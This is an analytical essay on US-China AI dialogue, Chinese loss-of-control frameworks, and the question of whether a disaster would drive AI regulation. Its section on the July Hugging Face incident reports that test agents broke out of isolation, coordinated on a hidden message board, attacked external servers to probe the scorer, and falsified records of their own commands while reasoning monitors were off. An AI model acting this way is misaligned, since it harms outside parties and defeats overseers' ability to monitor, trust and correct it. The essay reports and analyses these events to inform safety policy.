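The ministry was less fair in treating a businessman's essay as American policy. Trump did not want to slow AI down either. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media, it says, made the opposite accusation, calling Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give America the advantage.

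One could also reject Amodei's plan and still favor cooperation. Eleven days before the Global Times report, Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. She thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. Twelve days after the Global Times report, Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents. Chinese officials and experts seem willing to discuss accidents and misuse, but they won't accept a slowdown on terms that keep China behind.

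### How seriously Beijing takes loss of control

Cooperation also requires both sides to believe in the danger. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. If an AI system went rogue, Beijing could respond by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible.

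A government with that much power over its networks has more ways than most to stop a runaway system. But it couldn't switch off copies running in other countries, and a national internet blackout would itself be a disaster.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, had a different explanation for the relative calm. Thorbecke reports that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he acknowledged a need for balance. Thorbecke reasonably thinks that speeding up is the wrong answer for both countries. Chinese developers have also already had warnings. Kimi K3 found a way around the restrictions of a test environment in August, and DeepSeek cautions in a recent paper, co-authored by its founder,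 that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy".

Chinese regulators have been writing about losing control of AI for two years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how their language has changed. The September 2024 safety framework said that nobody could rule out a future AI that gained resources, copied itself, developed self-awareness and sought power, and so competed with humans for control. The 2025 version added that such an AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website tied that principle to threats to human survival.

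The Chinese government published a third version in 2026. According to Thorbecke, it warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) dates its publication to Monday 14 September, the same day the Global Times carried the commerce ministry's attack on Amodei's essay about the dangers of AI.

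These frameworks are guidance rather than law. The third also came out in English, apparently for Western readers, so some of its language may be diplomacy. The 2024 text is better evidence of sincere concern because it came out two years before the argument over Amodei's plan. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued more concrete guidelines. These require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and would leave users with the final say over an agent's decisions.

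China's government also worries about things that Washington doesn't. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen also considered American models such as Mythos a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. For Chen, controlling AI presumably includes keeping it from weakening the Communist Party, and American negotiators have no reason to help with that. The two governments share a narrower set of fears, mainly of hackers and of agents that nobody can stop, which researchers also raised in June.

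### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China had already held official talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

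That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president, and Asia Society blames this mainly on how the channel was staffed.

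Interest in cooperation returned in May 2026, a month before Wired's article. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes quiet discussions, before Trump's visit to Beijing, about reviving talks on an emergency channel. Officials attributed the discussions to alarm in both capitals over Claude Mythos. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the two presidents then agreed to a dialogue between their governments.

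The Wired report therefore can't have caused the decision to talk, and there is no evidence that it influenced the later steps. Casper and Lin were encouraging governments to continue an effort that was already under way.

The governments have since announced several more steps, some of them only in speech:

| Step | Who confirmed it, and how | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (agreed in May, set up in September) | Both governments, in writing | Whether it will do more than exchange views |
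| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments, in writing | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September) | China, in writing, as a plan | When the two militaries will sign it |
| "Guardrails" for AI (November) | Trump, in speech | What they would restrict |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (November) | The US Treasury secretary, in an interview | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

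Both governments published the September steps after Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which lists AI seventh of eight items. The White House's wording, which ChinaTechNews quotes, is nearly the same, but Washington promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing promised it "in" November.

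The governments also use different terms for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a promise to report "super intelligence incidents" could confuse anyone who didn't know about Trump's preference. The difference in terms could make it harder to reach the shared understanding that Lin hopes for.

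The more serious gap is that, as Berkowitz notes, nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1971 agreement specified both. Without a list of such incidents, an official who learns of a strange event at an AI company has to decide whether reporting it would embarrass the country, and will often wait.

Vague promises can still be useful if the two sides keep meeting. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working-level contacts because they could keep problems from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. The hourly test messages on the Cold War hotline support this view.

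The November steps are much less definite. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* reports Trump as saying, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum guardrails" instead. The difference could matter, because "joint" describes who would adopt the rules and "minimum" describes how strict they would be, but there is no text to check. Either phrase is little more specific than Angus's demand for guardrails in July.

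According to Thorbecke's column, China's account of the meeting referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Xi had used almost the same words at a conference in July, so this was not a new concession.

On the day of the meeting, Trump also told the assembled leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) both present this as a contrast. Trump's two positions are compatible because a government can reject worldwide rules and still make a deal with its main rival. The Cold War line was such a deal. BigGo Finance adds that Washington had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, so the governments were still competing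 as they talked about safety.

The account of the military understanding comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it to CNBC on 20 November after returning from Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's November report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* notes that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

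Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it may require less. Biden and Xi wanted humans to *control* a decision, whereas Bessent said that humans should always be *involved*. According to Wright, American forces fighting Iran have used Maven, a Palantir system, to sort battlefield information and help officials identify targets. Humans are involved in that process, and they would still be involved if an officer had ten seconds to approve each target. The promise would rule this out only if the governments defined how much time and information the officer must have. Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* at the end of November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

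Checking compliance would be even harder. Satellite photographs can show a drone, but not whether a person or a program chose its target. The 2024 nuclear promise is also hard to check, but each government has its own strong reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war. In an ordinary battle, the side that waits for a human may lose to the side that doesn't, so both will be tempted to interpret "involved" loosely.

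Trump and Xi had also planned to meet at the G20 summit in Florida, which would give them another chance to put the November understandings in writing. As of early December, it was unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November had taken place or whether the incident channel was staffed yet.

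## Would a disaster bring regulation? Company leaders, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton

Angus's essay ends by asking why anyone should need a disaster to come to their senses. Some people in the AI industry had already concluded that governments would need one, while others feared that a disaster would ruin the industry. The Economist reported such fears among company heads in March 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" in The Guardian on 17 June, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted a Chernobyl in the same newspaper on 3 November.

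None of them was reacting to Wired's report. The Economist published its report three months earlier, Russell had been using the comparison since at least February, and Hinton was talking about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers over the summer.

### What company leaders fear

According to Tangermann, the leaders in The Economist's report thought a Chernobyl-style event was bound to happen, and they feared for AI's reputation. Tangermann also quotes Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, who had told The Guardian a month earlier that the Hindenburg disaster "destroyed global interest in airships". Wooldridge saw "a similar moment" as a real risk for AI. The Hindenburg, a German passenger airship, caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, and 36 people died.

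Airships were already in trouble by then, though. Britain had given up on them after a crash in 1930, the US Navy had lost two of its largest, and aeroplanes were improving quickly. Within about two years, passengers could cross the Atlantic by flying boat. Unlike airships when the fire finished them off, AI has no obvious replacement. Aeroplanes may be a closer comparison. Crashes have killed hundreds of people at a time, yet the public has kept flying, partly because investigators' findings lead to new safety rules.

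The public would also have to know that AI was to blame. Tangermann mentions an American strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed more than 160 people, including dozens of children. The Pentagon was reportedly using Claude to select targets in that war, but the military refused to say whether it had used AI to plan this strike. If it had, AI may already have contributed to a disaster as deadly as many people imagine a "Chernobyl moment" would be, but the strike didn't become one because nobody outside the military knew what part AI had played.

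Some critics distrust any executive who talks about catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that AI executives shift attention from present harms to speculative future ones. It points out that the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played down the danger of its reactors. This is a fair reason for suspicion when an executive says that AI could end civilisation, but a weaker reason to doubt the fear The Economist reported, because a company gains little by telling investors that the public may soon hate what it sells.

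### The executive who saw Chernobyl as the best case

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a standard AI textbook and has campaigned for AI safety for years. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports his remarks at a summit in New Delhi. He said the head of an AI company had told him privately that the scenarios were so grim that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate".

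Russell gave the executive's reasoning more fully in a July podcast, which Gardels quotes at length in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. The executive didn't expect governments to step in until such a disaster happened, and thought that if they never did, a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe might follow. On this reasoning, a Chernobyl would be terrible but better than the alternative. Angus's closing question uses almost the same words, so he may well have had this story in mind.

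The argument holds only if governments won't regulate AI without a disaster. The executive evidently thought they wouldn't, but Russell doesn't seem to have reported any evidence for this beyond governments' inaction so far.

The story is also second-hand. Every version comes from Russell, who wants regulation and doesn't name the executive. It is still believable, because Russell told it consistently and some executives have said similar things in public. Gardels quotes Russell saying that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said this year that they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did.

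Russell explains the company leaders' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which they all keep racing even though they would prefer to stop together. In *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports Russell's belief that every leading AI chief executive "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone, because investors would remove anyone who let the company fall behind. A law could solve this by stopping every company at once, though a national law wouldn't bind foreign rivals. An executive can therefore sincerely ask for a rule while refusing to follow it voluntarily.

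Russell's own proposal doesn't require a disaster. AInauten's *Will it take a 'Chernobyl-scale disaster' for us to regulate AI?* (2026), a summary of his Guardian article, reports that he was responding partly to early signs of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help make themselves more capable. He wants governments to license frontier models and set minimum safety standards that developers must meet before building and releasing them. In New Delhi he also asked governments to decide how much risk of each kind of harm they would accept.

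Nuclear regulators already work somewhat like this. American regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year. Engineers estimate that chance from how often each pump, valve and backup fails and which combinations of failures would be dangerous.

Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for a frontier model. Unlike a pump, an AI agent might search for a way around its safeguards, so its failures are much harder to list in advance. A regulator could still refuse a licence to any company that couldn't make a convincing case for its model's safety. That would be a very strict rule at present, and Russell's critics could reasonably say it amounts to a ban. He could answer that a power company can't get permission to run a reactor by saying its risks are too hard to calculate.

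### Hinton's forecast

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI. Landymore quotes his forecast to The Guardian: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He imagined an attack on power generation that caused "a massive brownout" and took down the financial system or power grids for a long time. Futurism's headline changed "brownout" to "Blackout", though a brownout is usually a partial loss of power. In *AI-godfather slår alarm* ("AI godfather sounds the alarm"), published in the Danish newspaper B.T., Madsen (2026) mentions banks being out of action for a week.

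Hinton was talking about a disaster that people could recover from. He hoped it would "make them sit up and take notice", and explained that "them" meant world leaders other than Trump. That exception weakens the hope considerably, because many of the leading AI companies are American. If Trump didn't respond, other governments could restrict what those companies sell abroad, but they would have much less influence over what the companies build.

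His date also looks too confident. In 2015, hackers cut the power to roughly 230,000 customers in Ukraine after months of preparation, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. AI might shorten the preparation, but keeping a large grid down for a week would be much harder. Hinton has been wrong about timing before. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists. No disaster like the one he described had occurred by early December 2026, though his forecast runs to the end of 2027.

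A recoverable disruption might not change much, either. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Congress held a hearing, but the public didn't turn against automatic updates and no major law followed. But an attack would probably cause more alarm than an accident, and a week without banks would be far worse than the CrowdStrike failure.

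Madsen reports that Hinton wants much stricter safety requirements and independent checks before companies release the most advanced systems. 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026) ("AI godfather Hinton: a Chernobyl-level accident could happen in AI this year or next"), on the Chinese portal Phoenix, lists compulsory safety tests, third-party evaluation and common international standards. Constantin's *'We're creating alien beings'* (2026) reports that in October Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

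These measures suit an attack by people using AI, which is how the Phoenix article describes the coming Chernobyl. Landymore says the AI might also act on its own. Hinton takes that danger seriously too. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reports that he sees "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity and would prefer to slow everything down. He wasn't persuaded that American companies should press on in case China gets there first.

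A blackout caused by hackers might do little to reduce that larger danger, because politicians would probably respond by protecting against hacking rather than limiting what companies may build.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

Hinton also told The Guardian that there had already been a warning. Both Madsen and the Phoenix article confirm that he compared the July attack on Hugging Face to Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where part of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. The plant released little radiation, and nobody has clearly shown that the accident killed anyone.

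OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) give the fullest accounts. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had help with its investigation from a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet access and wanted each to work alone. But some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

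The agents communicated through the internal service they used to install software. On 8 July a stuck agent started a message board there by creating folders with messages in their names. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they found a way onto the internet, collected passwords that people had left exposed, and used previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

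The attack was pointless even as a way to cheat, because the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first described them as trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR's explanation, which is based on a closer look at the agents' messages, is more worrying because an agent that learns to deceive the scorer could spoil many more tests than one that steals the answers to a single test.

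Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions by replacing the command they had run with a harmless one. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the records it evaluated. This is a problem for Hinton's proposal, because an independent evaluator who relies on a model's records needs to know that the model hasn't altered them.

METR's investigation had limits as well. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

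Hinton's comparison to Three Mile Island fits well, and OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Both accidents did limited harm, and people missed warnings before both. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff repaired the software service and unknowingly wiped the board, but the people in charge didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. Before Three Mile Island, a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake in reading the situation. The manufacturer never passed its engineers' warnings on to the Pennsylvania plant.

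OpenAI also had a system for monitoring what models write while they reason, but it wasn't running on these tests. It would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Later experiments found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. OpenAI had understandably reduced these safeguards to measure the most its models could do, but the tests then needed much stronger containment.

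One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this warning "might be the last one we get". AI accidents won't necessarily grow gradually from a Three Mile Island to a Chernobyl and only then to something irreversible.

### The response to the attack

OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It now requires automatic monitoring of models' reasoning in tests like these. For the most severe alerts, staff must normally pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The changes are sensible, but OpenAI made them voluntarily and could relax them if a competitor pulled ahead.

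On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the attack, members of both parties in the House of Representatives presented a "kill switch" bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, links the bill directly to the attack, but the bill's sponsors had very probably started work on it earlier. One of them, Ted Lieu, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

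A shutdown order wouldn't have stopped this attack, because OpenAI didn't link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. A kill switch and an incident line between governments are both useful only if companies monitor their internal tests and quickly report what they find.

The timing also matters for Russell's and Hinton's proposals. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so safety tests required only before release would not have covered it. Russell's standards could have covered it because they would apply before a company builds a system.

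The Senate was also working on legislation by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, which could leave people in some states with less protection. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another bill. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some of them meant to help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

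LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, connects Congress's wider activity on AI to recent cyber incidents, but also cites sources who said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic largely motivated one bipartisan Senate bill. A researcher's public warning and a break-in with no reported deaths were therefore enough to get senior politicians in both parties drafting rules, which is evidence against the executive's view that only a disaster like Chernobyl would move them.

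However, drafting a law is much easier than passing one. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes Democrats still presenting new plans in October, one to make AI developers easier to sue and another on "catastrophic" risks. Apparently none of the main proposals had become law by early December. The executive could still be right about the last step.

### What followed the accident in 1986

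Chernobyl led to some good rules quickly and others slowly, and it contributed to some countries rejecting nuclear power. The international rules that came first dealt mostly with what governments should do after an accident:

| Accident | Response | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | December 1979 | American plant operators inspect one another and share lessons |
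| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on early notification | September 1986 | Governments warn one another of accidents that could spread radiation abroad |
| Chernobyl | Convention on assistance | September 1986 | Governments help one another in an emergency |
| Chernobyl | World Association of Nuclear Operators | May 1989 | Operators around the world review one another's plants |
| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 1994, in force from 1996 | Governments commit to basic safety principles and review one another's reports |

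The two conventions of 1986 took five months, which is fast for treaties that both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. The notification convention came into force a month later. It requires a government to report an accident's time, place and nature, along with information that helps other countries protect people. The Soviet Union had failed to do this in April.

Negotiators could work so quickly because much of the text already existed. After Three Mile Island, the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help in 1984 and 1985, but governments didn't make them binding. After Chernobyl, government experts turned them into draft treaties in about four weeks.

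This supports Russell's approach even if the executive is right that governments won't act without a disaster. Somebody still has to write good rules beforehand, or frightened officials will write rules in a hurry afterwards. A hurried rule can look like the American order of June 2026, which cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models without explaining why. The US-China incident channel resembles the notification convention, but the two governments haven't said what they must report.

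Preventing accidents took longer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came eight years after Chernobyl and has no penalties for countries that break it. Engineers made the other Soviet reactors of the same type safer within a few years, for example by changing the control rods and the fuel. But they had known about one of the dangers since 1983, when tests at a plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly *increase* a reactor's power. The designers had the kind of warning that Hinton hopes will make people pay attention, but they didn't correct the problem until after the disaster. Even then, the Soviet and later Ukrainian authorities kept other reactors at Chernobyl running until December 2000.

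The loss of public trust had large effects in some places. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy had closed its last plants by 1990. But worldwide, the number of reactors started each year had peaked in the mid-1970s, a decade before Chernobyl. Construction slowed because demand for electricity grew less than planners had expected, interest rates rose, and reactors cost far more and took far longer to build than their owners had promised. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl added public opposition and, in some cases, expensive new requirements. France, which had few fossil fuels of its own and a strong government programme, kept opening reactors through the 1990s.

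An AI disaster would therefore probably damage the industry most if AI companies were already unprofitable. If businesses and governments depended on AI by then, they would have strong reasons to keep using it, as France did with its reactors.

Rejecting AI would also protect a country less than rejecting nuclear power does. Italy closed its nuclear plants, which removed the risk of an accident at home, though it kept buying French nuclear electricity and fallout from abroad could still reach it. A country that banned AI would still have hospitals, banks and power stations connected to the internet, and foreign hackers could use AI agents to attack them.
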